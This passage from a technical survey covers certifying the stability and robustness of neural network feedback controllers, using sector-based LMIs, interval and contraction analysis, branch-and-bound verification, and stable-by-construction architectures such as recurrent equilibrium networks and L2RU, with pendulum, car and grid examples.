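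In one example, a network with two observations and one action, the entries were 2.65 and 1.61. These imply a Lipschitz constant of at most 3.10, compared with 5.83 from the product of spectral norms. The first bound is not always smaller, because taking absolute values ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights, which can be substantial in wide layers.

Montazeri Hedesh and Siami also replace the SDP. They consider *positive* loops, whose states never become negative if they start nonnegative, as with concentrations or populations. For these loops it is enough to check that the matrix for the lower limits has no negative entries off its diagonal and that every eigenvalue of the matrix for the upper limits has a negative real part. The check took about 25 microseconds, compared with 0.68 seconds for the method of Yin and colleagues on the same network. *Local Stability and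 Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) computes tighter limits that hold within a given region and estimates the set of starting states from which the loop returns to equilibrium.

Taking absolute values also discards the signs of the slopes, which interval arithmetic keeps. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, starts with a box of states and computes the range of inputs that each neuron can receive. These ranges limit the neurons' slopes, and multiplying the weight matrices and slope ranges layer by layer gives an interval for every partial derivative of the network. *Neural Exponential Stabilization of Control-affine Nonlinear Systems* (2024) includes a similar algorithm. Such calculations can prove that a slope observed to be one-sided is one-sided throughout the box.

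Davydov uses the intervals to certify contraction instead of an L2 gain. Contraction means that trajectories approach each other exponentially. His storage function is a neural network and can vary with the state. To test the resulting matrix condition over a box, he replaces every off-diagonal entry with its largest possible magnitude and computes one eigenvalue. This test is fast but conservative, so he splits the region into smaller boxes and tests each one.

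Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, make the matrix test exact for the intervals they compute. With ten states, a matrix has 100 entries, and checking every combination of their upper and lower limits would take more than $10^{30}$ eigenvalue computations. They use a known theorem to reduce this to 1,024 combinations, one for each choice of ten signs. On a model of a quadrotor drone, they trained a controller together with its certificate for a ten-dimensional region in less than ten minutes. The number of combinations doubles with each additional state, so the twenty-state grid would need about a million eigenvalue computations for every box. Jin and Lavaei's multipliers avoid this enumeration.

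## Certificates computed from the trained network's weights

After training, the weights are fixed, so a certificate can use their values. This matters most for unstable plants. The slope limits of the previous section usually cannot certify these plants, because a policy that always outputs zero also satisfies the limits but leaves the plant unstable. With the weights, one can prove that a particular policy pushes the state back toward the equilibrium. For most networks the proof holds only near the equilibrium, so it gives a region of attraction instead of a global guarantee.

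### Separating the neurons from the weights

A network's only nonlinear parts are its activation functions, and Yin and colleagues separate these from the weights. Let $z$ be the list of all neuron inputs and $h$ the list of all neuron outputs. A policy with two hidden layers and no biases that observes the whole state is then

$$z_1=W_1x,\qquad z_2=W_2h_1,\qquad u=W_3h_2,\qquad h=\phi(z).$$

All of these equations except $h=\phi(z)$ are linear, so one can merge the linear ones with a linear plant. The result is a linear system connected to a column of scalar functions.

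A *sector* then replaces the exact formula of each scalar function. The function lies in the sector $[\alpha,\beta]$ if its graph lies between the lines through the origin with slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which means

$$(h-\alpha z)(\beta z-h)\ge0 .$$

The solver looks for a function $V(x)=x^\top Px$ and nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_i$, one per neuron, such that

$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)+\sum_i\lambda_i(h_i-\alpha_iz_i)(\beta_iz_i-h_i)<0$$

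whenever $x$ and $h$ are not both zero. Both $x_{k+1}$ and $z$ depend linearly on $x$ and $h$, so this is an LMI in $P$ and the multipliers, with one row for each state and each neuron. Along real trajectories the sum is nonnegative, so $V$ falls at every step. Control theorists call such a $V$ a *Lyapunov function*. It proves stability without disturbances. For an L2 bound, one adds the disturbance $w$ to the plant equation and puts $\gamma^2|w|^2-|y|^2$ on the right-hand side.

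### Why tanh needs a local sector

For inputs of any size, tanh lies in the sector $[0,1]$. This sector also contains the function that is always zero, so a certificate based on it must also cover a policy that does nothing.

The unstable plant $\dot x=x+u$ with the one-neuron policy $u=-2\tanh x$ has no global certificate, because the loop isn't globally stable. The action never exceeds 2 in magnitude, so a state that starts above 2 grows. The loop does return to zero when $|x|$ starts below about 1.92, where $2\tanh x$ is larger in magnitude than $x$.

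If $|x|$ stays below some limit $\nu$, a tighter sector holds. On that range, tanh lies on or above the straight line from the origin to its value at $\nu$ (and below it for negative inputs), so the lower slope rises from 0 to

$$\alpha=\frac{\tanh\nu}{\nu}.$$

With $V=x^2$ and $h=\tanh x$, this gives $\dot V=2x^2-4xh\le2(1-2\alpha)x^2$, which is negative if $\alpha>0.5$. This holds for every $\nu$ below 1.92, so the certified region in this example reaches the true boundary.

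If a disturbance is added to the action, the same sector bounds the L2 gain by $1/(2\alpha-1)$, provided that the state stays within $\pm\nu$. The table gives the largest disturbance for which the storage function proves that the state stays in this range when the loop starts at rest.

| Limit $\nu$ on the state | Lower slope $\alpha$ | L2 bound | Largest certified disturbance (L2 norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
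| 0.1 | 0.997 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.762 | 1.91 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | 0.603 | 4.83 | 0.68 |
| 1.9 | 0.503 | 152 | 0.15 |

A wider range admits larger states but loosens the sector. Past some point, widening the range further worsens the bound and limits the certificate to smaller disturbances.

Analyzing a network with several layers requires an input range for every neuron. Yin and colleagues choose a limit $\delta$ for the inputs to the first layer's neurons and compute the other limits from it. A tanh neuron whose input is at most $\delta$ in magnitude has an output of at most $\tanh\delta$, so the input to a neuron in the next layer is at most $\tanh\delta$ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. This bound can be pessimistic in wide layers. With $\delta=0.1$ and 32 weights of size 0.5, the bound on the next neuron's input is 1.6, and its lower slope drops to 0.58, even if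 the weights have mixed signs and mostly cancel.

The proof also has to show that the first layer's inputs stay within $\delta$. It is not enough to start there, since the next step could take the state outside. Yin and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to the ellipsoid $x^\top Px\le1$ and require the ellipsoid to lie inside the permitted range. For the $i$th neuron, with weights $W_{1,i}$, the condition is

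$$W_{1,i}\,P^{-1}\,W_{1,i}^\top\le\delta^2 ,$$

which one can also write as an LMI. If the state is in the ellipsoid, the sectors hold, so $V$ falls and the next state is in the ellipsoid too. By induction the state never leaves, and it converges to the equilibrium. The SDP looks for a large ellipsoid by minimizing the trace of $P$, and one repeats it for several values of $\delta$.

If the network has biases, its neurons receive nonzero input at equilibrium. Each neuron's sector then consists of lines through its equilibrium point instead of the origin. This works for a known linear plant, but the version for uncertain plants assumes an equilibrium at zero, so Yin and colleagues trained their pendulum policy with zero biases.

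### A pendulum and a car

Both of their examples use policies with two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning with a time step of 0.02 seconds. The pendulum weighs 0.15 kg and is 0.5 m long. Its motor can supply at most 0.7 newton meters of torque, enough to hold the pendulum still up to about 72 degrees from upright.

The motor's limit and the sine in the pendulum's equation are also nonlinear, and each has its own local sector. Yin and colleagues assume that the angle stays within 0.73 radians (42 degrees) and set $\delta=0.1$. Solving the SDP then gives an ellipse of starting states for which both assumptions hold. At $\delta=0.1$ the first layer's lower slope is 0.997, so the certificate covers only states at which that layer is almost linear.

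The second example is a car that follows a lane at 28 m/s. Its four states are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error, and their rates of change. The steering passes through an actuator with unknown linear dynamics of L2 gain up to 0.1. During training the road curved at random, but the analysis assumes a straight road, so the certificate does not bound how far a bend pushes the car from its lane.

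For the car, they also tested a Zames–Falb constraint with a one-step delay, which compares each neuron's output at one time step with its output at the next. With this constraint, the SDP had solutions up to $\delta=1.4$, compared with 0.67 for sectors alone. The lower slope could therefore be as small as 0.63 instead of 0.87.

At $\delta=0.6$, the determinant of $P^{-1}$ grew from $3.2\times10^5$ to $1.1\times10^6$. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as Yin and colleagues describe, so the region became about 1.9 times as large. The constraint adds one filter state per neuron. If nothing else needs a filter, $P$ grows from a 4-by-4 matrix with 10 independent entries to a 68-by-68 matrix with 2,346.

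### Normalizing only the hidden layers

Training can make the LMI test of Yin and colleagues easier to pass. The small-gain method of Takase and colleagues scaled every weight matrix, which weakened the policy too much. Their other method scales only the hidden layers, then applies the LMI test after training. Scaling alone no longer proves stability, because the unscaled output layer can make the policy's gain arbitrarily large.

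The one-neuron policy shows why it can still help. Replacing $-2\tanh x$ with $-(2/c)\tanh(cx)$ keeps the slope at zero at $-2$, but the loop then returns to the origin from every state with $|x|<1.92/c$. Halving the inner weight from 1 to 1/2 doubles the region of attraction, and the certified region grows with it. The largest action also rises from 2 to 4, so the actuator has to be able to supply it.

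Takase and colleagues tested the method on their unstable linearized pendulum, which the small-gain test could not handle, using policies with two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons. They compared ordinary PPO with three normalized versions, which had these spectral norms after training:

| Training | First layer | Second layer | Output layer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.42 | 4.20 | 1.17 | 16.8 |
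| Hidden norms 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.84 | 1.71 |
| Hidden norms 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Hidden norms 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 2.53 |

The output layer partly compensated for the smaller norms of the hidden layers. Normalized policies scored about as well as ordinary PPO and moved the pendulum more smoothly. They also had larger certified regions, the largest with hidden norms of 0.5. The policy with the smallest norms learned more slowly, but after 200,000 training steps the trajectories of all three policies were nearly the same. Takase and colleagues plot the regions for one of three training runs and don't give their areas.

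The simulations start at an angle of $\pi$ radians, where a real pendulum hangs straight down and gravity exerts no torque on it. In the linear model, the gravitational torque keeps growing with the angle, so this starting point does not represent a hanging pendulum. The certificate also applies only to the linear model, which has no torque limit.

On the aircraft, a policy with hidden norms of 1 and an output norm of 24 performed almost the same as ordinary PPO and had a larger certified region. Its small-gain product is $30.8\times24\approx739$, far above the limit of 1. Most of the performance lost under the small-gain method was therefore due to its conservative test, since stability did not require such weak control.

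### Controllers with memory

A policy that observes positions but not velocities needs memory to estimate what is missing. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, train controllers with an internal state $\xi$:

$$\xi_{k+1}=A_K\xi_k+B_1h_k+B_2y_k,\qquad u_k=C_1\xi_k+D_1h_k+D_2y_k,\qquad h_k=\phi(C_2\xi_k+D_3y_k).$$

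Some of these terms bypass the neurons, so a linear controller remains when every neuron's output is zero, and it can stabilize an unstable plant by itself. Gu and colleagues can therefore use the global sector $[0,1]$ for tanh, whereas the policies of Yin and colleagues needed local sectors.

For fixed weights, the stability condition is an LMI as before. When the weights are unknown too, products of weights and entries of $P$ appear, and the problem is no longer convex. Gu and colleagues rearrange the condition so that the weights enter linearly, but it then contains both $P$ and its inverse $Q$. With a single state, the difficulty is the term $1/q$, which is not linear in $q$. They replace it with its tangent at the current guess $\bar p$:

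$$\frac1q\ \ge\ 2\bar p-\bar p^2q,\qquad\text{with equality at } q=1/\bar p .$$

The tangent never exceeds the curve, so the new condition is stricter than the original, and any controller that satisfies it is stable. The matrix version works the same way.

Training alternates between two steps. A policy gradient step changes the weights to increase the reward, without accounting for stability. An SDP then finds nearby weights, together with a new $P$, that satisfy the convex condition. The next tangent touches the curve at this new $P$, so the current controller also satisfies the next condition and the SDP always has a solution. The certificate gives the bound $|x_k|\le c\,\rho^k|x_0|$, with a constant $c$ that depends on $P$ and a decay rate $\rho$ that the designer chooses.

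The method was tested on six tasks, most of them using controllers with 16 internal states and 16 neurons. The largest task was a linearized model of the ten-generator New England grid, with 20 plant states, 20 internal states and 20 neurons. All runs finished within tens of minutes on a 36-core machine. When ordinary policy gradient was applied to the same kind of recurrent controller, trajectories from some starting states diverged on every task except the car. With the projected controllers, all the trajectories shown converged, and final rewards were higher on several tasks.

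The comparison gives the projected method an advantage, because the SDP uses the plant's equations and ordinary policy gradient does not. On the cart-pole, the car and the grid, the projected method reached its final performance after a single step, which suggests that its performance on those tasks came mostly from the plant model rather than from learning.

The guarantees are also weaker for the two pendulum tasks, where Gu and colleagues set $\rho=1$. With this value, the inequality proves that the state stays bounded but not that it converges. For the nonlinear pendulum, the bound on the sine term holds only for angles up to 1.4 radians, and their theorem has no condition that keeps the angle in that range.

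The time needed to solve the SDP limits the size of the controller. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the combined number of internal states and neurons, and solution time typically grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Doubling the number of states and neurons therefore multiplies the time by about 64, and training requires solving the SDP again after every update.

Postponing the certificate avoids most of these SDPs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this for neural observers in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*. They first train the network to satisfy the stability inequality at sampled points, which requires only evaluating a formula. Then they fine-tune the weights by gradient descent on the largest eigenvalue of the LMI's matrix until that eigenvalue is negative. Training on samples does not prove stability, but it gives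 the fine-tuning a better starting point than random weights.

### Networks defined by an equation

Gu and colleagues leave implicit networks to future work. In these networks, neurons can feed back into each other within a single time step. Calafiore and El Ghaoui provide certificates for them in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*. Without biases, the policy is

$$h=\phi(Wh+Uy),\qquad u=Ky+Lh ,$$

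so the neuron outputs $h$ are the solution of an equation. An ordinary layered network is the special case in which $W$ passes signals only from earlier layers to later ones, and one can then compute $h$ layer by layer.

For other matrices $W$, the equation may have no solution or several. With one ReLU neuron, $h=\max(0,h+1)$ has no solution, while $h=\max(0,2h-1)$ has two, 0 and 1. Calafiore and El Ghaoui therefore test well-posedness before stability. They take the absolute value of every entry of $W$ and require the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix to be below 1. The test is sufficient but not necessary, since it rejects $h=\max(0,-2h+y)$, which has exactly one solution for every $y$. During training they require the absolute values in each row of $W$ to sum to less than 1, which is stricter but easier to enforce.

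The stability LMI then has the same form as for layered networks, with one row for each state and each neuron. A related LMI bounds the discounted cost by $x_0^\top Px_0$. If the discount factor is below 1, the cost bound alone does not prove stability.

These LMIs use global sectors, so they cannot certify the kind of controller for which Calafiore and El Ghaoui show a clear advantage over linear control. Their example is the unstable plant $x_{k+1}=1.5x_k+u_k$ with actions limited to $\pm1$ and starting states spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. The policy is $-1.5x$, cut off at $\pm1$, which two ReLU neurons with biases can represent exactly. Its average sum of squared states is 0.361. Every linear controller that respects the limit, even one with memory, averages at least 0.417, because its slope must be at most 1 to stay within the limit at the largest starting states. The two-neuron loop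 returns to zero only from $|x|<2$, so no sound global test can certify it. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove its performance by direct calculation and recommend a separate regional check for such cases.

### Checking the dissipation inequality box by box

A sector allows each nonlinear function to take any value between two lines, independently of the others. Much of the conservatism of the LMI tests comes from these combinations, most of which never occur. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, by Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (April 2026), evaluates the known functions directly. Their method looks at a bounded set of states, $V(x)\le r$, and disturbances of size at most $d$. For every such pair, it checks two inequalities for the next state $x^+$:

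$$V(x^+)\le r,\qquad V(x^+)-V(x)\le\gamma^2|w|^2-|y|^2 .$$

The left inequality keeps the state in the set forever, and summing the other over time gives the L2 bound $\gamma$. The disturbance can continue indefinitely as long as it never exceeds $d$, whereas the certificates in the one-neuron example limited its total energy.

The software, α,β-CROWN, checks the inequalities by *branch and bound*. It encloses the states and disturbances in a box and propagates bounds through each operation of the plant, the policy and $V$. If these bounds don't prove the inequality for the whole box, the software splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again. The bounds get tighter as the pieces shrink, unlike those from a fixed sector. Components without a known formula still need a quadratic constraint.

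The test pendulum had the same mass and length as Yin and colleagues' pendulum, but less friction, a torque limit of 0.75 newton meters and a time step of 0.01 seconds. The disturbance was an extra torque of up to 0.075 newton meters, and the output was the angle and angular speed. The controller had eight ReLU neurons and two internal states, so the closed loop had four states. Junnarkar and colleagues fixed the L2 bound at 100 and maximized the certified set. In a separate experiment, they removed the disturbance and certified stability with an unknown actuator error of up to 25 percent of the torque. Areas in the table are in radians times radians per second, and the times include training.

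| Method | Area with L2 bound 100 | Time | Area with unknown actuator error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI with local sectors | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| Branch and bound, same controller and $V$ | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Branch and bound, trained $V$ | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Branch and bound, trained $V$ and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The best L2 result is 78 times the LMI baseline, and changing only the verification method accounts for a factor of 51. With actuator error, the best result is only about ten times the baseline. The LMI baseline could also have been stronger, because it kept $P$ fixed and searched only over the sectors, the multipliers and the size of the set, whereas the program of Yin and colleagues chooses $P$ to enlarge the region.

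Junnarkar and colleagues defined $V$ as a quadratic function multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, which a small network computes from the state. During training, they used a gradient search to find states and disturbances that violated the inequalities, then reduced the violations. The final proof certified an area of 12.5 for the trained controller. The same search found no violations up to an area of 13.1, which gives an idea of how much the proof misses.

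The areas include every combination of angle and speed that is safe for at least one internal state of the controller, so the controller may have to start from a suitable internal state. The L2 bound is loose. Under a constant disturbance of 0.075, it limits the long-run RMS output only to 7.5, in units that mix radians and radians per second. The guarantee that the state never leaves the certified set is more useful for lasting disturbances.

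The proof has two gaps. The software can verify only strict inequalities, and both sides of the L2 inequality are zero at the origin, so Junnarkar and colleagues exclude a ball of radius about 0.03 around the origin. A loop that settles spends most of its time in that ball, and a complete L2 proof needs a separate argument there. They also find the box around the certified set by sampling and add a small margin, but this does not guarantee that the box contains the whole set.

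An LMI grows with the number of neurons, which is why the full SDP of Wang, Seiler and colleagues ran out of memory on deep networks. Branch and bound is limited mainly by the number of states and disturbances. Four states and one disturbance form a five-dimensional box, and halving every side gives 32 smaller boxes. For a grid with twenty states and a disturbance at each of ten generators, halving every side once would give about a billion. The software splits selectively and would not need all of them, but its largest certified loop here has four states, compared with 40 for the grid and controller of Gu and colleagues. Junnarkar and colleagues combined the two methods, using LMIs to obtain the initial controller and storage function.

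## Policy architectures that keep the loop stable for every weight setting

Gu and colleagues have to solve an SDP after every training update, because a gradient step can move the weights out of the certified set. The alternative is to build the policy so that every weight setting lies in the certified set. Training then needs no projection or test afterwards, and the guarantee holds for any reward and any optimizer.

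### Free parametrization

Take a policy with a single internal state $\xi$,

$$\xi_{k+1}=a\,\xi_k+y_k,\qquad u_k=c\,\xi_k,$$

and suppose the small-gain test requires its L2 gain to be below $\gamma$. If $|a|<1$, the gain is $|c|/(1-|a|)$, so the admissible pairs are those with $|c|<\gamma(1-|a|)$. Gradient descent on $a$ and $c$ can leave this set. Instead, one can train two other numbers, $\alpha$ and $\kappa$, and compute the weights from them:

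$$a=\tanh\alpha,\qquad c=\gamma\,(1-|a|)\tanh\kappa .$$

For any real $\alpha$ and $\kappa$, the gain is $\gamma\,|\tanh\kappa|$, which is below $\gamma$. The reward's gradient can be computed through the two formulas with the chain rule, so training uses ordinary gradient descent.

The map above is a *free parametrization*, meaning that it takes unconstrained numbers to admissible weights. It is also *complete*, which Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025) define in *L2RU* as reaching almost every admissible weight setting. The spectral normalization that Takase and colleagues use is free but far from complete, because it excludes every network in which a small layer compensates for a large one.

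Training a freely parametrized policy can be much faster than training with projection. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Barbara and colleagues, 2021) compares such a policy with the projection method of Gu and colleagues on a linearized cart-pole. With 20 neurons, one training epoch took 0.03 seconds for the freely parametrized policy and 0.64 seconds with projection. With 140 neurons, the times were 0.18 and 36.76 seconds. Part of the gap may come from software, because the projection method called Python routines from a Julia program, but its time also grew much faster with the number of neurons.

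A free parametrization does not make the training problem convex, so gradient descent can still end at a poor policy, although that policy will be stable.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

For a network with many neurons, the admissible set is defined by an LMI, and no simple formula like the one for $c$ is available. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, found a way to satisfy the LMI automatically. Their network, abbreviated REN, combines the internal state of Gu and colleagues' controllers with the implicit neurons of Calafiore and El Ghaoui:

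$$\xi_{k+1}=A\xi_k+B_1h_k+B_2y_k+b_1,\qquad h_k=\phi(D_{11}h_k+C_1\xi_k+D_{12}y_k+b_2),$$

with an action $u_k$ that is a linear function of $\xi_k$, $h_k$ and $y_k$ plus a bias. The requirement is contraction.

The usual contraction test contains products of the weights with the unknown matrix $P$ and the multipliers. Revay and colleagues multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix $E$ and the neuron equation by a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ of multipliers, and then treat the products, such as $F=EA$, as the unknowns. The condition becomes

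$$\begin{bmatrix}E+E^\top-P & -\mathcal C_1^\top & F^\top\\ -\mathcal C_1 & 2\Lambda-\mathcal D_{11}-\mathcal D_{11}^\top & \mathcal B_1^\top\\ F & \mathcal B_1 & P\end{bmatrix}\succ0,$$

where the script letters are the multiplied versions of $B_1$, $C_1$ and $D_{11}$. Each block is now a simple linear expression in the unknowns, so one can work backwards. Take any square matrix $X$ and form $H=X^\top X+\varepsilon I$ with a small positive $\varepsilon$. $H$ is positive definite whatever $X$ is. Setting the matrix above equal to $H$ and reading off its blocks gives weights that satisfy the condition. The entries of $X$ are the numbers that one trains.

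With one state and no neurons, the calculation fits in a line. Call the entries of $H$ $p$, $q$ and $r$, with $q$ off the diagonal. Then $P=r$, $F=q$ and $E=(p+r)/2$, so the state equation is $\xi_{k+1}=a\xi_k$ with

$$a=\frac FE=\frac{2q}{p+r}.$$

Positive definiteness means $q^2<pr$, and $\sqrt{pr}$ is never larger than $(p+r)/2$, so $|a|<1$.

The middle block also guarantees that the neurons' equation has exactly one solution, which Calafiore and El Ghaoui have to test separately.

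Every contracting REN has some finite incremental L2 bound. Revay and colleagues set this bound to a chosen value $\gamma$ by adding terms to $H$ that depend on $\gamma$ and on the input and output weights. The same construction can impose passivity.

Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) can represent all stable linear systems and any deep feedforward network. To show that they train at a useful scale, Revay and colleagues fitted RENs with 75 states, 150 neurons and about 118,000 parameters to vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter, using the standard Adam optimizer. The main drawbacks are that solving the neurons' equation is slow for large models, and that sparse patterns such as convolutions are hard to impose because the construction mixes all the weights.

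### The L2RU model

Another drawback of RENs is that they must compute time steps one after another. Structured state-space models avoid this by confining the memory to linear systems, whose response to a long sequence can be computed in parallel. L2RU is a structured state-space model with a prescribed L2 bound.

An input first passes through a matrix $E$, the encoder. It then goes through $r$ layers. In layer $i$, a linear system $g_i$ with L2 bound $\gamma_i$ feeds a static nonlinear function $\mu_i$ with $\mu_i(0)=0$ and Lipschitz constant at most $\zeta_i$, and the layer adds the result to its own input:

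$$y_i=\mu_i(g_i(y_{i-1}))+y_{i-1}.$$

By the triangle inequality, each layer amplifies the L2 norm by at most $1+\gamma_i\zeta_i$. A final matrix, the decoder, produces the output. To give the whole model a bound $\hat\gamma$, Massai and colleagues train an unconstrained matrix $\tilde H$ and rescale it:

$$H=\frac{\hat\gamma}{\|\tilde H\|\,\|E\|\prod_i(1+\gamma_i\zeta_i)}\,\tilde H .$$

Training can then give the layers any gains, and the decoder compensates. The resulting bound is loose in the same way as the product of spectral norms. With three layers and $\gamma_i\zeta_i=1$, the decoder has to compensate for eightfold amplification, even if the layers respond to different frequencies and never amplify the same signal.

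It remains to parametrize linear systems with a given bound. The *bounded real lemma* is the LMI that computed the H-infinity norm in the small-gain section, here with an added matrix $D$ for the direct effect of input on output. One version of it requires

$$\begin{bmatrix}W & Y\\ Y^* & Z\end{bmatrix}\succ0,\quad W=\begin{bmatrix}P&PA\\A^*P&P\end{bmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{bmatrix}PB&0\\0&C^*\end{bmatrix},\quad Z=\begin{bmatrix}\gamma I&D^*\\D&\gamma I\end{bmatrix},$$

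where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. Massai and colleagues give two parametrizations. The diagonal one makes $A$ a diagonal matrix of complex numbers $\exp(-e^{\mu_j}+i\,e^{\theta_j})$, which have magnitude below 1 for all real $\mu_j$ and $\theta_j$. It fixes $P=A^*A+\varepsilon I$ and scales $D$ to have norm below $\gamma$, so $W$ and $Z$ are positive definite. $B$ and $C$ appear only in $Y$, and dividing a freely chosen $Y$ by a large enough number makes the whole matrix positive definite. Because $P$ is fixed in advance, this map misses some admissible systems.

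The dense parametrization lets $P$ vary and is complete for systems with equal numbers of states, inputs and outputs. The encoder and decoder adapt it to other input and output sizes. The dense parametrization's matrix $A$ has no special structure, so the computer has to simulate the system step by step.

Massai and colleagues tested how much the incomplete map limits performance by training the dense and diagonal versions to imitate a linear system with eight states and an L2 gain of 3, using prescribed bounds from 1 to 12. Neither version's gain exceeded its bound. The dense version reached the target's gain once the bound was moderately above 3. With a bound of exactly 3, its gain stayed slightly below the target's because the formulas become numerically sensitive near the limit. The diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even when the bound was much higher, and its prediction error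 was substantially larger at every bound.

They also compared complete three-layer models on measurements from two connected water tanks, a standard benchmark for learned models:

| Linear part | Parameters | Test error (RMSE) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,358 | 0.316 ± 0.054 | 83.2 s |
| Diagonal | 1,385 | 0.430 ± 0.140 | 12.9 s |

They estimate that these errors would rank about 6th and 16th among the benchmark's published entries. The L2 bound was trainable in this comparison, so the errors do not measure how much a fixed bound would reduce accuracy.

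In a feedback loop, the program usually has to simulate a nonlinear plant step by step anyway. Massai and colleagues note that the diagonal version then loses much of its speed advantage, which favors the dense version. Zakwan and colleagues still use the diagonal version as the controller in their mobile-robot experiment.

### Feeding back the disturbance

An L2-bounded policy must still satisfy the small-gain condition, so its gain must be small when the plant's gain is large. A sufficiently accurate model of the plant removes this restriction.

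Let the plant be

$$x_k=f(x_{k-1},u_{k-1})+w_k ,$$

where the disturbance $w$ now acts on the state directly and $w_0=x_0$ stands for the starting state. Assume that the policy observes the whole state, that $f$ is known, and that the plant is stable by itself: whenever $u$ and $w$ have finite energy, so does $x$. At every step, the policy can compute what the model failed to predict,

$$w_k=x_k-f(x_{k-1},u_{k-1}),$$

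and choose its action from the disturbances so far, $u=M(w)$. Here $M$ is an *operator*, a map from whole signals to whole signals. It has to be causal, and it has to be stable in the sense that it turns finite-energy signals into finite-energy signals.

Every such policy gives a stable loop. The subtraction recovers $w$ exactly, whatever actions the policy has taken, so the input to $M$ does not depend on its output. If $w$ has finite energy, then $u=M(w)$ does too, and therefore so does $x$. When $M$ has L2 gain $g_M$ and the plant satisfies $\|x\|_2\le g_F(\|u\|_2+\|w\|_2)$, the same steps give

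$$\|x\|_2\le g_F\,(1+g_M)\,\|w\|_2 .$$

There is no upper limit on $g_M$.

The converse also holds. If a causal policy $u=K(x)$ gives a loop that turns finite-energy disturbances into finite-energy states and actions, then the map $M$ from $w$ to $u$ in that loop is causal and stable. Applying $u=M(w)$ reproduces the same actions and hence the same states. *MAD* (Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) states both directions as one theorem. Searching over all stable operators $M$ is therefore the same as searching over all stabilizing policies.

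For example, the system $x_k=0.5x_{k-1}+u_{k-1}+w_k$ has an L2 gain of 2 from $u$ to $x$. The policy $u=-x$ gives the stable loop $x_k=-0.5x_{k-1}+w_k$, but it fails the small-gain test because the product of the loop gains is 2. Written as disturbance feedback, the policy is $u_k=-0.5u_{k-1}-w_k$, which is a stable operator, so the theorem covers it. The theorem also covers $u=-100\,w$, which raises the L2 gain from $w$ to $x$ from 2, without control, to 198. The architecture therefore guarantees a finite gain, but the size of that gain depends on training.

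### The gain condition under model error

Real models have errors. Let the true plant be $\hat f+\Delta$, where $\hat f$ is the model and $\Delta$ the error. The policy can then compute only

$$\hat w=x-\hat f(x,u)=w+\Delta(x,u),$$

with time indices left out. This signal depends on the actions, so $M$ is in a feedback loop again. Suppose the error's norm is at most $g_\Delta(\|x\|_2+\|u\|_2)$. Substituting the plant's bound for $\|x\|_2$ and $\|u\|_2\le g_M\|\hat w\|_2$ gives

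$$\big(1-g_\Delta(g_F+1)g_M\big)\,\|\hat w\|_2\le(1+g_\Delta g_F)\,\|w\|_2 .$$

As in the small-gain proof, one derives this for signals cut off at a finite time and then lets the time grow. The loop is stable if the bracket is positive, which means

$$g_M<\frac{1}{g_\Delta\,(g_F+1)} .$$

The less accurate the model, the smaller $g_M$ must be, and a perfect model imposes no limit. A prescribed L2 bound is useful again here because an L2RU or a REN can serve as $M$ with $g_M$ set in advance.

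If the coefficient 0.5 in the example is really 0.6, then $g_\Delta=0.1$ and $g_F=2.5$, and the condition allows $g_M$ up to 2.86. The true limit is 4, where $u=4\hat w$ makes the effect of a constant disturbance accumulate without bound. The condition is stricter because it covers errors that depend on the action as well as the state. Both $g_\Delta$ and $g_F$ must be proved upper bounds.

### Reacting to surprises when the state is hidden

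Most policies do not observe the whole state, and many plants are unstable without control. For linear systems, Youla and Kučera independently solved both problems in the 1970s. Their parametrization starts from one stabilizing controller and expresses all the others through a stable system $Q$, the *Youla parameter*.

Wang, Barbara and colleagues let $Q$ be a nonlinear network. They need an *observer*, which runs a copy of the plant's model and corrects it with the measurements:

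$$\hat x_{k+1}=A\hat x_k+Bu_k+L\tilde y_k,\qquad \tilde y_k=y_k-C\hat x_k,\qquad u=-K\hat x+Q(\tilde y).$$

The term $-K\hat x$ is the *base controller*, a conventional linear law that stabilizes the plant. The signal $\tilde y$ is the difference between the actual and the predicted measurement, which they call the "surprise", and it serves as the reconstructed disturbance. The estimation error $x-\hat x$ follows a stable linear equation driven only by process disturbances and sensor noise. The action enters the plant and the observer in the same way, so it cancels out of the error, and $Q$ again receives a signal that it cannot influence. They prove that the loop is contracting with a finite incremental L2 gain for every $Q$ that has these two properties, and that every controller achieving such a loop has this form.

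Using a REN as $Q$ gives a *Youla-REN*. On the linearized cart-pole, an unstable plant, the Youla-REN reached the lowest cost in the fewest epochs over ten random seeds. The baselines included the projection method and policies that added a network acting on the raw measurements to the same base controller. The Youla-REN also worked with random search, which perturbs the parameters and compares the resulting costs. Every perturbed policy is stable without a projection, which would make random search difficult.

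*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang et al., 2025) extends the design to nonlinear plants. It assumes that the base controller already gives a contracting loop with a finite incremental gain, and that the observer has both properties too. The observer must also reproduce the plant exactly when it starts from the right state and there is no disturbance, and the equations must satisfy mild smoothness conditions.

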